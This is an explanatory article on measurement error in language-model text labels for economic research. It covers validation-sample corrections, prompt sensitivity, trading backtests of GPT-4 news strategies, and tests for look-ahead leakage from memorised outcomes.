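For each combination, they regressed the company's share return over the next 1, 5 and 10 days on the labels. The table gives the coefficients in percentage points. The ranges leave out the lowest and highest 5 percent of combinations.

| Return over | Positive label: median | Positive label: range | Negative label: median | Negative label: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | −0.22 | −2.48 to 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.09 to 3.47 |
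| 5 days | 0.14 | −1.79 to 0.47 | 1.08 | −0.20 to 2.33 |
| 10 days | 0.64 | −1.58 to 1.19 | 1.16 | −0.13 to 2.51 |

These differences are very large compared with the average one-day return in the sample, which was 0.045 percent. Five of the six ranges run from negative to positive, and Ludwig and colleagues report that the statistical significance of the coefficients also changes. Sampling luck can't explain the differences, because every regression used the same headlines and returns.

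The coefficients' signs look reversed, since bad news appears to raise share prices. This is probably because each model also rated the size of the news, and the regression allows a label's effect to grow with that rating. The coefficients in the table therefore estimate a label's effect only for headlines with a rated size of zero, and good news could raise returns on average even if its coefficient were negative. If few headlines had ratings near zero, the coefficients would also be extrapolations, which are unstable. The table probably overstates how much the 45 combinations disagree about the average effect of good news.

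Results were steadier in a second test, on the policy topics of 10,000 bills in the US Congress. The researchers related five topics to three facts about each bill, such as whether its sponsor was a Democrat. The estimates clearly included both positive and negative values for only one of the 15 pairings. Their sizes still varied a lot. For example, Democratic sponsorship raised the estimated share of health bills by anything from 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. None of these models is close to the best available in late 2026. Stronger ones may agree more, but models that agree can share the same bias.

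### Subtracting the bias

The remedy is to measure the model's errors on a validation sample and remove their effect. When the label is the outcome, this takes four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the texts and have people label it.
2. On the remaining texts, regress the model's labels on the explanatory variables.
3. On the validation sample, subtract each human label from the model's label, and regress the difference on the same explanatory variables.
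4. Subtract the slopes in step 3 from the slopes in step 2.

In the example, step 2 gives a slope of 0.20. In the validation sample, the model's share of hawkish labels is 0.08 too high in high-inflation months and not too high in other months, so step 3 gives 0.08 and the corrected slope is 0.12. If the share had been 0.08 too high in both kinds of month, step 3 would have given zero and the slope would have needed no correction.

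Equation 14 in the December 2025 version of the paper has a sign error. It prints a plus, which would turn 0.20 into 0.28 and double the error in the estimate. The correct sign is a minus, as in the appendix derivation, and the text below the equation also describes a subtraction.

When the label is the explanatory variable, the correction has to be made twice. A regression slope is a ratio, and labelling errors affect both the top and the bottom. For a regression with one explanatory variable and no constant, the corrected slope is

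[avg(M·Y) − avg((M − H)·Y)] / [avg(M²) − avg(M² − H²)],

where M is the model's label, H the human label and Y the outcome. The first average in each bracket comes from the main sample and the second from the validation sample.

The idea is decades old, and economists have recently revived it for machine-generated labels. *Estimation and Inference with AI-Generated Data* (2026), a set of methods lectures by Melissa Dell and Ashesh Rambachan for the National Bureau of Economic Research, covers it alongside newer tools. Variants include prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning.

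### How precise the corrected slope is

The corrected slope is uncertain because the main sample is finite and the validation sample used to measure the bias is usually small. A bootstrap accounts for both sources of uncertainty. The researcher draws texts at random from each sample, with replacement, until each new sample is as large as the original, and then recomputes the corrected slope. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the slopes gives a 95 percent confidence interval. Sentences from the same meeting tend to resemble one another, so with central bank text it is safer to draw whole meetings than individual sentences.

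The approximate intervals below are for the inflation example, with people labeling 250 extra sentences split evenly between the two kinds of month. The calculation assumes that the sentences are independent, so real intervals would probably be wider.

| Method | Slope | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Human labels only | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.24 |
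| Model labels, corrected | 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.17 |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it excludes the correct value. Labelling more sentences with the model would only narrow it around the same wrong estimate. Matching the corrected estimate's precision with human labels alone would take nearly 1,200 labels.

The correction doesn't always beat the human labels. When both samples are small parts of a much larger collection, the condition that Ludwig and colleagues derive simplifies to

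(variance of model labels) / n + (variance of errors) / v < (variance of human labels) / v,

where n is the number of texts in the main sample, v is the number in the validation sample, and each variance is of the label or error multiplied by the explanatory variable. In other words, the model's errors have to vary less than the labels themselves, by enough to make up for the uncertainty in the main sample.

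In the example, if the mistakes went equally in both directions, the correction would stop helping once the model got about 21 percent of the hawkish-or-not labels wrong. Current models are close to that error rate on stance. The better results on the standard FOMC test imply that models get about 30 percent of three-way labels wrong, which gives an average error rate of 20 percent when each class becomes a yes-or-no label. An economist studying stance may therefore gain little from the model's labels unless the model does better on the texts in question. Some methods address this by giving the model's labels less weight when they are less reliable.

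According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), the corrected estimate is more precise when it uses the model's probabilities for all labels instead of only the most likely label. A sentence with a 0.51 probability of being hawkish then counts differently from one with a 0.99 probability.

### How the correction performs in tests

Trained annotators had already labelled the congressional bills by topic, so Ludwig and colleagues could check the correction against a known answer. For each combination of topic, explanatory variable, model and prompt, they drew 1,000 samples of 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250 bills in each. They then recorded how often a 95 percent confidence interval contained the slope that human labels gave on all 10,000 bills. The 5th percentile in the table describes a combination that did worse than 95 percent of the others.

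| Model | Uncorrected, median | Uncorrected, 5th percentile | Corrected, 250 labels, median | Corrected, 125 labels, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 38% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 89% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5 nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 90% |

GPT-4o's uncorrected labels did almost as well as the corrected ones in the typical regression, but much worse in some others. The paper recommends the correction even with 125 labels. At that size, the correction removes the average bias, but the 95 percent intervals are somewhat too narrow and contain the correct value about 90 percent of the time. With 500 labels, they contain it 94 percent of the time.

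With 250 human labels, the corrected slopes were always more accurate on average than slopes from those labels alone, but with 1,250 the two were about equally accurate. When the topic was the explanatory variable, the corrected slopes were more accurate in many regressions but not all.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. It used 18 models to label texts for 37 social science tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The paper counted a conclusion as wrong if human labels on the same texts led to a different one.

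GPT-4o's labels produced a statistically significant difference in 26 percent of the cases where human labels produced none. Where human labels did produce one, GPT-4o's labels gave no significant difference 32 percent of the time and a significant difference in the opposite direction 4 percent of the time. Averaging the two kinds of case gives an error rate of 31 percent, the lowest of any model tested. Drawing conclusions at random would give an error rate of about 62 percent.

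Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because a p-value of 0.049 from human labels and 0.051 from the model's labels counted as a missed effect. Error rates were highest near the 0.05 threshold but remained substantial far from it. In one task, even a model with a high weighted F1 of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time.

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of combining human and model labels. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false positive rate of around 10 percent, while mixing human and model labels without a correction gave 30 to 40 percent. The corrections brought false positives down to the expected level but missed more real differences, raising the miss rate by up to 60 percentage points.

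This contradicts the results on bills less than it seems to. An uncorrected regression detects more of the real effects partly because its intervals are too narrow, so intervals of the correct width will miss some of them. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) offers a more useful comparison for an economist choosing between a correction and a small set of human labels. On four datasets, two corrections came closer on average to a reference model than a small number of expert labels did, though the better of the two performed inconsistently across datasets.

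### Drawing the validation sample

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends having experts label 5 to 10 percent of the collection. Precision depends mostly on the number of labels, so a percentage is a poor guide. Five percent of the IMF's 25 million sentences would be 1.25 million, far more than needed, while the same share of 200 FOMC statements would be ten, which is far too few. An economist with 200 statements could label them all by hand.

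It also matters which texts people read. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) illustrates this with 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements, in which a small language model identified the remote jobs. With the model's labels, remote jobs paid 0.086 log points (about 9 percent) more than comparable on-site jobs. The corrected gap was 0.14 log points (about 15 percent).

Researchers often check a model by reading a sample of the texts it flagged and counting how many are right. That check would have missed the problem here, because nearly all the flagged texts were right but the model had overlooked 55 percent of the remote jobs. It identified jobs when remote work was mentioned at the top of a short advertisement and missed them when it was mentioned once in a long one. Long advertisements tend to be for better-paid jobs, so within groups of similar jobs, the missed ones paid 8 log points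 more than the ones the model identified. When Farahat kept the number of misses in each group the same but chose them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared.

Misses are hard to study because they are mixed in with the other texts the model did not flag. They made up about 7 percent of these advertisements, so a simple random sample of 250 would contain only about 18, too few to measure precisely how their pay differs. Farahat's solution is to sample flagged and unflagged texts separately within each group, read more where misses are likely, and weight the results afterwards. Researchers studying Fed communication could, for example, read extra "neutral" sentences from months when rates were about to change.

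Annotators also shouldn't see the outcome. In Farahat's data, the relationship between pay and a person's remote-work labels was about three times as steep when the person could see the salary as when it was hidden, although the evidence is only suggestive. The BIS researchers checked their news labels against the same day's move in rate expectations, so those labels would be a poor validation sample for measuring how news affects markets.

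*Jawboning the Fed* uses language models to label events in which a politician publicly presses the Fed for lower rates. It estimates that each event reduces near-term rate expectations by about one basis point. In a check of the labels, human readers agreed with 77 of the 97 that the models had marked as pressure for lower rates. The researchers argue that the other 20, which were false alarms, should only bias the estimate towards zero.

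That is true if the false alarms fall on ordinary days. If the models tend to mislabel articles as dovish pressure when investors already expect a cut, the bias could go the other way. The researchers could test this by comparing the errors in their human-checked sample with market moves on the same days, though 20 false alarms wouldn't allow much precision. The check also covered only the final stage of sorting. An earlier stage had cut 7,707 events to 923, and nobody checked the discarded events for real pressure the models had missed.

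### What human labels can't settle

A corrected slope is the one the annotators' labels would have given, so it reflects any mistakes in their instructions. The annotation guide for the standard FOMC test counts rising inflation as hawkish. An economist who uses these labels to test whether the Fed sounds more hawkish when inflation rises will find that it does, partly by definition, and checking the labels against a validation sample will not reveal the problem. The economist needs a guide that tells annotators to judge only what officials say about policy.

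For a vague concept such as hawkishness, a researcher might drop human labels and define it as whatever a given model labels hawkish. Ludwig and colleagues point out that this makes the regression valid by definition but leaves the more interesting question unanswered. If the slope is positive under most prompts and negative under the rest, it is unclear what the regression shows about central banks.

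Other researchers have looked for corrections that don't need human labels for the texts being studied. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses at least three imperfect labels for each text, from people or models. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) divides a large dataset into separate samples, gets a different measurement from each, and uses the measurements to correct one another. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) uses a bootstrap to correct the bias from yes-or-no labels. According to Farahat, that method needs only the model's error rates, which can come from another dataset, but it assumes that the errors are essentially unrelated to whatever else affects the outcome. That assumption does not hold for the missed remote jobs.

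Ludwig and colleagues are sceptical of using one prompt or model to correct another, because models are trained on much the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. For example, three models may all wrongly label "strong growth" as hawkish, so getting the same label from each doesn't show that it is correct. These methods may still be the best option when human labels are impossible to get, but people can usually label central bank sentences, which take less than a minute each.

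### Making the result reproducible

A company can change a closed model without telling its users. Ludwig and colleagues cite work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling in which the same prompts to GPT-4o gave different results from month to month, with no announced change to the model. A correction estimated on January's labels may therefore be wrong for labels made in June. Researchers should label the validation sample and the main sample with the same model version, prompt and settings, at about the same time.

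Models whose trained weights are public avoid this problem, because a researcher can keep a copy. *Jawboning the Fed* used specific versions of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek and kept only labels that at least two agreed on. It also used a temperature of zero; temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. This reduces variation, but *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) had models repeat the same data analysis ten times and found that results could differ even at zero. For many reasoning models, users can't set the temperature at all.

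Variation between runs is often a smaller problem than variation between prompts. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96 percent of the variation was between responses rather than between repeated forecasts for the same response. *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024) tested three older models. None exactly reproduced its own labels, but changing the prompt reduced agreement more than repeating the run did. Averaging several runs reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove a bias that appears in every run.

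The choice of prompt gives researchers room to find the result they want. With 18 models and a handful of prompts each, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant difference for 94 percent of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. With only the seven best models, they could still do so for 70 percent. They recommend that researchers publicly commit to their models and prompts in advance and report the results from every combination they try.

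The correction reduces what a researcher can gain by searching across models and prompts, because every combination then estimates the same slope, the one from human labels. But with only 250 human labels, the corrected slopes from 45 combinations would still differ by chance, and a researcher who reported only the largest would exaggerate the effect. Publishing the model's labels, the human labels and the exact prompts lets others rerun the regression and the correction, even after the company has withdrawn the model.

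## Testing whether text forecasts returns and earnings

A regression with corrected labels can show that news and share prices move together. To profit from this, an investor also needs the news to arrive before the price changes, and the change to exceed the cost of the trade. Researchers check both with a backtest, which simulates following a trading rule on past data.

### Designing the backtest

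A backtest needs the time of each article as well as its date, and it should use the first price at which a reader could have traded. Suppose a company announces a large contract at 7:12 in the morning. Its shares closed at $100 the day before, open at $103 and close at $103.50. A model that labels the headline "good" appears to have predicted a rise of 3.5 percent, but someone who read the headline and bought at the opening price earned only about 0.5 percent by the close. The backtest should also leave out headlines such as "Shares jump 8 percent", which report the movement the model is supposed to predict.

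The return means little without a cheap alternative beside it, such as holding the whole market or counting positive words. It also needs an adjustment for risk, usually through a regression like

return above cash = α + β × (market return above cash) + error.

Beta (β) measures how strongly the strategy moves with the market, and alpha (α) is the average return that the market doesn't explain. In a year when the market earns 20 percent more than cash, a strategy with a beta of 1.3 should earn about 26 percent more than cash, even without any skill. The Sharpe ratio, another common measure, is the average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of returns, scaled to a year. The American stock market's Sharpe ratio has been roughly 0.4 to 0.5 over the long run.

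A test should also include companies that later failed or left the market. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) measured the effect of leaving them out. A strategy for small Indian companies earned 26.17 percent a year when tested on the 252 current members of an index, but 21.23 percent on all 1,437 companies that had belonged to it during the period. Over nine years, an investment would have grown about eightfold in the first test and less than sixfold in the second. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) adds that the same problem can affect question sets for language models if people write the questions knowing what happened.

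The number of strategies tried also matters. Alpha Architect describes a study that added ChatGPT's reading of company news to a momentum strategy, which buys shares that have recently risen. The researchers tried 512 combinations of settings on data from October 2019 to December 2023. If 512 unrelated strategies had no ability to predict returns, the best would still show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 by luck over a period that long. These 512 resembled one another, so the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone would be lower.

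The researchers set aside January 2024 to March 2025 for a final test. But the headline improvement in the Sharpe ratio, from 0.57 to 0.69, is for the full sample, which seems to include the years they used to choose the settings. A deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for the number of attempts, but only if researchers disclose all of them, including discarded prompts.

### What trading costs leave

Suppose a signal earns 0.21 percent a day before costs, and buying and selling each cost 0.10 percent. One round trip a day leaves 0.01 percent. Over 252 trading days, ignoring compounding, trading costs reduce the return from 53 percent to 2.5 percent. If each trade cost 0.11 percent, the strategy would lose money.

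Many text strategies are long-short, meaning they buy shares with good news and sell short those with bad news. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. Researchers usually quote the return for a dollar on each side, so the investor pays for two round trips. The same 0.21 percent then becomes a loss of 0.19 percent a day. Whether a paper quotes costs per trade or per round trip also matters, because a round trip is two trades.

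### GPT-4 and overnight headlines

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) makes the best-known case that a general-purpose model can forecast returns. Lopez-Lira and Tang argue that investors are slow to absorb news that takes effort to interpret, so a model that interprets it correctly straight away can predict where the price will drift over the next day or two.

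In the October 2025 version of their paper, Lopez-Lira and Tang studied 159,137 headline observations on 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024. They used a fixed version of GPT-4 whose training data stopped in September 2021, so that it could not have learned the outcomes in training. They asked the model whether each headline was good, bad or uncertain for the company's share price in the short term. They also removed repeated stories and headlines that only reported a price move.

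About 82 percent of the headlines came out when the market was closed. For these, the strategy entered positions at the next opening price and exited them at that day's close. Lopez-Lira and Tang measured the initial reaction separately from the later drift.

| | Overnight news | News during trading hours |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reaction: share of days with the right direction | 93.3% | 88.8% |
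| Initial reaction: average return | 3.06% | 4.44% |
| Later drift: share of days with the right direction | 58% | 55% |
| Later drift: average daily return before costs | 0.34% | 0.50% |
| Later drift: Sharpe ratio before costs | 2.97 | 2.63 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang make clear that nobody could have earned the initial reaction by reading the headline. That result mainly shows that GPT-4 interprets news much as the market does. The percentages also refer to the whole day's portfolio, which averages out mistakes on individual headlines. The actual forecast is of the drift that follows, and that result is much weaker, though its Sharpe ratio of 2.97 would still be excellent if an investor could achieve it in practice.

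How much an investor could keep depends heavily on costs. These are the total returns on overnight news for the whole period.

| Cost per round trip | Total return |
|---|---|
| None | About 700% |
| 0.05% | Over 300% |
| 0.10% | Over 100% |
| 0.20% | Unprofitable |

A trading cost of 0.20 percent eliminates the strategy's daily return of 0.34 percent because the strategy replaces nearly all of its long and short positions each day. Turnover is about 190 percent, which makes the daily cost 1.9 × 0.20, or 0.38 percent. Replacing only a quarter of the portfolio each day cut turnover to 46 percent but, with a round-trip cost of 0.10 percent, raised the Sharpe ratio only slightly, from 1.29 to 1.34.

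Most of the profit came from bad news. The short side earned 0.26 percent a day and the long side 0.08 percent, so an investor who couldn't sell short would have earned less per day than the cost of one round trip at 0.10 percent. The fixed costs in the table represent commissions and the effect of trades on prices. They exclude the fee for borrowing shares, which can be high for shares of small companies that have just had bad news.

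The drift was also far larger for small companies. The next day's return was about 0.98 percentage points higher after a positive label than after a negative one for companies in the smallest size group, and 0.17 points higher for the rest. Without the smallest companies and shares priced at $5 or less, the strategy still gained over 300 percent before costs, or roughly a fifth of a percent a day. At the same turnover, a round-trip cost of 0.10 percent would erase nearly all of that gain. Large companies' shares are cheaper to trade, so a professional might have kept more.

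Testing on data from after the model's training cutoff is a strength, but the test doesn't show what investors could have done at the time. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so nobody could have used its labels during the first 17 months of the 32-month test, when the results were best.

### Using the whole representation of an article

Asking a model whether news is good or bad reduces an article to one answer. Kelly, Xiu and Chen (2024) argue in *Expected Returns and Large Language Models* that this discards useful information and makes the result depend on how well the researcher writes prompts. They present their own method as a way to capture more of the information in the text.

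Kelly and colleagues predict returns from an article's embedding, the long list of numbers with which a language model represents a text. A regression on past articles and returns gives each number a weight, and the weighted sum for a new article is the predicted return. The researcher doesn't have to decide what makes news good. Li (2024), in *Discussion*, notes that the study covers 16 share markets and news in 13 languages. Kelly and colleagues report that larger models predict returns better and that combining many models works best.

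In *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026) summarise the 2026 version of the study and the work on GPT-4. They conclude that prices take up to a few days to absorb news, and that sophisticated investors can earn a small but statistically significant profit after trading costs. That profit seems much more modest than the returns before costs might suggest.

Lopez-Lira and Tang compared the two approaches on their own headlines. For overnight news, OpenAI embeddings gave a Sharpe ratio of 2.53 before costs, compared with 2.97 for GPT-4's labels. For news during trading hours, which provided fewer training examples, the ratios were 1.71 and 2.63. The test put the embedding method at a disadvantage, because the regressions were trained on only six months of headlines at a time and the fitting procedure stopped after ten steps, a tenth of the software's usual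 limit. Lopez-Lira and Tang describe the results as lower bounds for both approaches.

Didisheim and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that embeddings can isolate what they call "pure news", which predicts returns for up to 18 months. Using 6.7 million Reuters articles, they averaged the embeddings for each company in each month, then removed the roughly 10 percent of the variation that 132 company characteristics and the company's industry could have predicted. A long-short portfolio built from the remaining "pure news" had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 from 1996 to 2022, compared with 1.4 for the best of a large collection of known return patterns.

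For companies above the median size on the New York Stock Exchange, the Sharpe ratio fell from 3.1 to 1.4. Much of the effect therefore came from smaller companies, whose shares cost more to trade. But the strategy uses monthly data, so it should need far less trading than one that replaces its portfolio every day. Language models trained only on earlier text gave somewhat weaker results, though still stronger than any of the known patterns. Bryan Kelly, who also works for the investment firm AQR, co-wrote both this study and the earlier one, so this study is not an independent check.

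### What the 74.4 percent figure measures

Kirtac and Germano (2024), in *Sentiment trading with large language models*, report that OPT, an open model from Meta, predicted stock returns with 74.4 percent accuracy. BERT reached 72.5 percent, FinBERT 72.2 percent and a finance dictionary 50.1 percent. They used 965,375 articles about American companies from January 2010 to June 2023.

The model had to predict whether a share would beat the market over three days, starting on the day the article came out. Those three days include the initial reaction and any price movement earlier that day. If an article published at 3 p.m. reported a morning jump, labelling it positive would count as a successful forecast as long as the gain lasted. The 74.4 percent figure therefore mixes how well the model interprets news with how well it forecasts, and can't be compared with the 58 percent for drift in the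 GPT-4 study.

The training and test periods also overlap completely because Kirtac and Germano put a random 20 percent of the articles in the test set. OPT could therefore have trained on one article about a company and been tested on another from the same day, with the same three-day return as the correct answer for both. A filter removed near-copies, but two differently worded stories about the same event could pass it. Training on articles up to 2018 and testing on later ones would have avoided most of this problem.

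The overlap may not be the main reason for the high score, because FinBERT scored almost as well as OPT even though, according to the paper, it needed no further training on these returns. FinBERT more likely scored well because the returns included the publication day. In the GPT-4 study, a FinBERT model got the direction of the initial reaction right on 90 percent of days, but got the direction of the later drift right on only 48 percent.

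A separate regression found that OPT's scores also predicted the next day's return, which is closer to a real forecast. But the regression used all 965,375 articles, including those OPT was trained on. The trading test gained 355 percent after costs of 0.10 percent per trade, but it ran from August 2021 to July 2023, a period that also overlaps with the training data.

That gain looks too high even apart from the overlap. The paper reports an average daily return of 0.55 percent, which would compound to well over 1,000 percent in two years. If the 355 percent gain covers the same period as that average, it implies trading costs of about 0.20 percent a day, or one round trip. A strategy that replaces both its long and short positions daily makes two round trips, and paying for both would leave a gain of roughly 80 percent.

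Other numbers in the paper raise doubts about the calculations. The table of daily returns gives a standard deviation of 0.18 percent and a largest return of 237 percent, but with 965,375 observations, that one return would push the standard deviation above 0.24 percent. The stated split should also have left about 618,000 articles for training, but the paper gives 193,070.

The workshop version, *Enhanced Financial Sentiment Analysis and Trading Strategy Development Using Large Language Models* (2024), repeats the 74.4 percent and the random split. It lists positive returns for buying the whole market and for selling it short, which can't both be right for the same portfolio. Its limitations section discusses computing costs and overfitting but not the overlap in dates.

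### Forecasting earnings from conference calls

Earnings are a cleaner target than returns because a company either beats analysts' forecasts or misses them. *FinCall-Surprise* (2025) collected transcripts, recordings and slides from more than 2,600 company conference calls between 2019 and 2021. It tested how well 26 models could predict whether a company's earnings per share in the next quarter would beat the analysts' average forecast.

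Many of the open models had high accuracy mainly because they usually predicted that companies would beat the forecasts, and most companies did. Closed commercial models gave more balanced predictions. Some models fine-tuned on narrow financial data lost much of their ability to follow instructions. Models that could process audio and images struggled to use the recordings and slides.

Always answering "beat" is right 85 percent of the time but scores only 0.46 on macro F1, the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores. When Liu and colleagues reran the test, their two newer models scored 0.52 and 0.50, similar to the models in the original study.

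Predicting the next earnings surprise from an earnings call may be hard even for a model that understands the call well. Analysts listen to the same calls and revise their forecasts afterwards, so the surprise reflects what they missed, plus three months of events that nobody on the call could have known about. A useful baseline would therefore include the company's previous surprises and recent changes in analysts' forecasts.

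Even a good forecast of earnings surprises wouldn't necessarily be profitable. If investors know that most companies beat the published forecasts, share prices probably already reflect this. To make money, a model would have to identify unexpected misses, or companies that will beat forecasts by more than investors assume.

### Reruns with more stocks and more years

Published trading strategies often look best when tested on a few famous companies over a short period. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) retested such strategies over longer periods and on more stocks, using lists of the companies that existed at the time. The advantages that earlier studies reported shrank markedly.

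The paper also identifies a subtler form of survivorship bias. A company often joins a share index because its price has risen. If a backtest for 2015 includes companies that joined the index in 2020, it gives the strategy an unfair advantage by selecting shares that were likely to have risen in between, even if none of the original members are missing.

Judging by its title, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents that make their own trading decisions. An agent that mostly buys shares will look skilful in a rising market, but an investor could get the same return more cheaply from an index fund.

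These criticisms apply less to the GPT-4 headline study, which covered thousands of companies and found almost the same average return after adjusting for five common risk factors. Its weakness is that it has only two years and eight months of data. According to the rerun study, daily strategies generally need at least three years.

### Why a real gain may shrink

Suppose a headline justifies a 2 percent rise in a company's share price. Quick readers push the price up by 1.4 percent at the opening, and the other 0.6 percent follows as slower investors work out what the news means. Someone with a good model can buy at the opening and earn that 0.6 percent. If half of the slower investors start using a similar model, the opening rise might become 1.7 percent, which would halve the remaining gain to 0.3 percent even though the model's labels are as accurate as before.

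Lopez-Lira and Tang formalize this argument. In their theory, adoption moves the first price closer to the model's estimate, but some predictability remains because trading is costly and risky. Their results over time fit this prediction.

| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs, overnight news |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

Over the full period, a round-trip cost of 0.10 percent lowered the Sharpe ratio by about 1.7. If that cost had the same effect in 2024, the strategy lost money that year.

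Lopez-Lira and Tang acknowledge that the decline is only suggestive evidence that adoption erodes profits. The Sharpe ratio of 6.54 is very imprecise, because a ratio measured over three months has a standard error of about 2. The timing also fits the adoption explanation poorly, since the largest fall came between late 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Some hedge funds had begun using generative AI earlier that year, but changing market conditions as interest rates rose could also have contributed.

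In an i3 Invest interview, *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira said that the basic strategy had probably already stopped working but might do better in less efficient markets. *Large Language Models and Return Prediction in China* offers some support for the second point. Its combined model earned 90 percent a year with companies weighted equally and 69 percent with larger companies weighted more heavily, or roughly 0.36 and 0.27 percent per trading day. If the portfolio changed completely each day and a round trip cost 0.20 percent on each side, trading would cost 0.40 percent a day, more than either version earned.

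Comparing types of news could help separate investors' use of these models from other causes of the decline in drift after news. GPT-3.5 interpreted dividend announcements about as well as GPT-4 but was clearly worse on share deals by company insiders. If investors' use of the models caused the decline, drift after dividend news should have faded first, and drift after insider deals should have faded only once stronger models became common. There is no obvious reason why a general change in market conditions would produce that order.

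## Detecting look-ahead leakage

Lopez-Lira and Tang avoided leakage by testing GPT-4 only on headlines published after its training cutoff. Most researchers want a longer history, so they run backtests over years that the model's training data covers. They then have to find out whether the model is forecasting from the text or reproducing an outcome it learned in training.

### How outcomes get into a model

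On July 28, 2020, Eastman Kodak announced a $765 million loan from the US government to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. Its shares rose by as much as 318 percent the next day, and the press covered the jump for months. Those articles describe the loan and the jump together, so a model trained on them learns to associate the two. Ordinary training does not separate what people knew on July 28 from what they learned on July 29.

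In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and the date July 29, 2020, and asked whether the share price closed higher or lower than the day before. Meta's open model, which has a training cutoff of December 2023, assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". If a researcher adds a news headline and asks whether the news is good, the model may answer "good" because of the headline or because of what it learned about July 29 in training, and the researcher can't tell which from the answer.

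The Kodak case shows that the model learned the outcome, but it is a poor example of a forecast because the headline in the paper's example prompt, which begins "Kodak Triples on Loan", already reports a price jump. A model with no knowledge of July 29 would probably call that headline good news too.

Leakage can also affect reading tasks. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if they knew what happened next. Knowing the outcome wouldn't change how an analyst identifies a company's name, but it might change how they judge the tone of a 2007 article about the housing market. A model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash may label the article negative even if it seemed optimistic at the time. A human-labelled test set might not reveal this problem, because annotators working today also know about the crash.

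Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove a more general result. A researcher wants the answer a model would give if its training had stopped on the forecast date, but can observe only the answer of a model also trained on later data. An accurate answer could come from skill or memory, and an inaccurate one could come from a lack of skill or from the model imitating a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome. They conclude that backtests over the training period can't measure forecasting ability. Their conclusion holds if the researcher has only the forecasts. The tests below add other evidence, such as the model's answers to questions that contain no news, but each test depends on its own assumptions.

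### Completing a text from its first half

The simplest test checks whether the model has memorised the text. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019 and asked it to complete them. It reproduced 60 headlines exactly, and also completed 344 of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress. Telling the model to ignore later information made little difference, as it then reproduced 73 headlines and 330 bill descriptions.

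An exact match is strong evidence that the model trained on that text, especially if the missing half contains figures that would be hard to guess. But a model can also learn from an article without being able to recite it, so the 60 headlines are a minimum.

A more serious limitation is that the test measures whether a model memorized the text, not whether it learned the outcome. A model could reproduce the Kodak headline without having learned that the shares jumped the next day. It could also have learned about the jump from other articles without training on that headline.

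The results on bills show why researchers need to check separately whether a model has memorised the outcome. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91.2 percent of the time, and the Senate 92.5 percent. Because so few bills passed, always predicting failure would have been right 92.6 and 94.0 percent of the time. Ludwig and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's accuracy to training on the bills. The model had memorised some of the descriptions, but its accuracy is not evidence that it had memorised the votes.

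### Looking for events nobody could have foreseen

In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) looked for knowledge that no forecaster could have had. They gave Llama 2 companies' earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict the risks each company faced. According to Ludwig and colleagues, the model mentioned Covid-19 in more than 25 percent of cases. The disease didn't get that name until February 2020, so every mention must be leakage.

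*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) describes a second test, in which a model predicts the winners of close elections. A single correct answer is weak evidence of leakage, because a guess would be right about half the time. But guessing would get at least 15 of 20 right only about 2 percent of the time.

The Covid-19 test works only around sudden events with distinctive names, so it can't show whether a backtest over a quiet year such as 2013 is contaminated. It also detects leakage only when the model mentions the event in its output. A model might predict that an airline's profits will fall in 2020 because of what it learned about the pandemic, but attribute the forecast to fuel costs.

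### Asking for the figures

Researchers can test whether a model recalls data from any period by asking for a published figure and giving only its name and date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, whose training cutoff was October 2023. For some dates before the cutoff, it gave the exact level of the S&P 500. It also gave unemployment rates to within a tenth of a percentage point and precise figures for quarterly economic growth. It recalled individual share prices better for well-known companies and recent dates. They found no recall of figures from after the cutoff.

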